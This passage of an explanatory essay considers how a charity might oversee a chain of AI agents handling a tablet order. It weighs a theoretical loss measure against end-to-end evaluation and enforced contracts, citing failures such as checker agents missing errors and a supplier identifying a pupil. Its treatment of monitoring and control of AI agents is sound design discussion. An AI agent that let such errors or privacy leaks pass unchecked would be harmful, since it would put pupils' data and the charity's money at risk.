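Ferreira's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Its measure doesn't count anything the mandate omits, so leaving the tablets at the school gate could be scored as a loss of zero. The charity also can't decide whether to delegate from this measure alone. A loss of 11 may be acceptable if the staff would have found a seller worth only 80, but not if they would have found one worth 90.

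### Testing the whole chain

These failures are a strong reason to evaluate the chain end to end, with the charity judging the final result by what it actually wanted. Its staff would notice the missing tablets even though no contract mentioned the gate. They could also discover, before anyone finds the shared folder, that the checkers are missing too many errors. The chain also gets credit when one agent repairs another's mistake.

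But it provides little evidence about rare failures. If 300 real orders go well, the charity can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, provided conditions stay the same. If the charity then replaced an agent, it would have to start again. The staff may also never learn that a supplier has identified a pupil. Contracts are better suited to these cases because they can forbid an act in advance and show which agents a change affects.

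For the tablet order, I would use enforced contracts for payments and pupils' data, where a single mistake could do lasting harm, and judge the choice of tablets by how well they work at the school. When the staff find a new kind of failure, they can add a term to the contract to cover it. After the theft, for example, the delivery agent would have to get a named member of staff to sign for the tablets.
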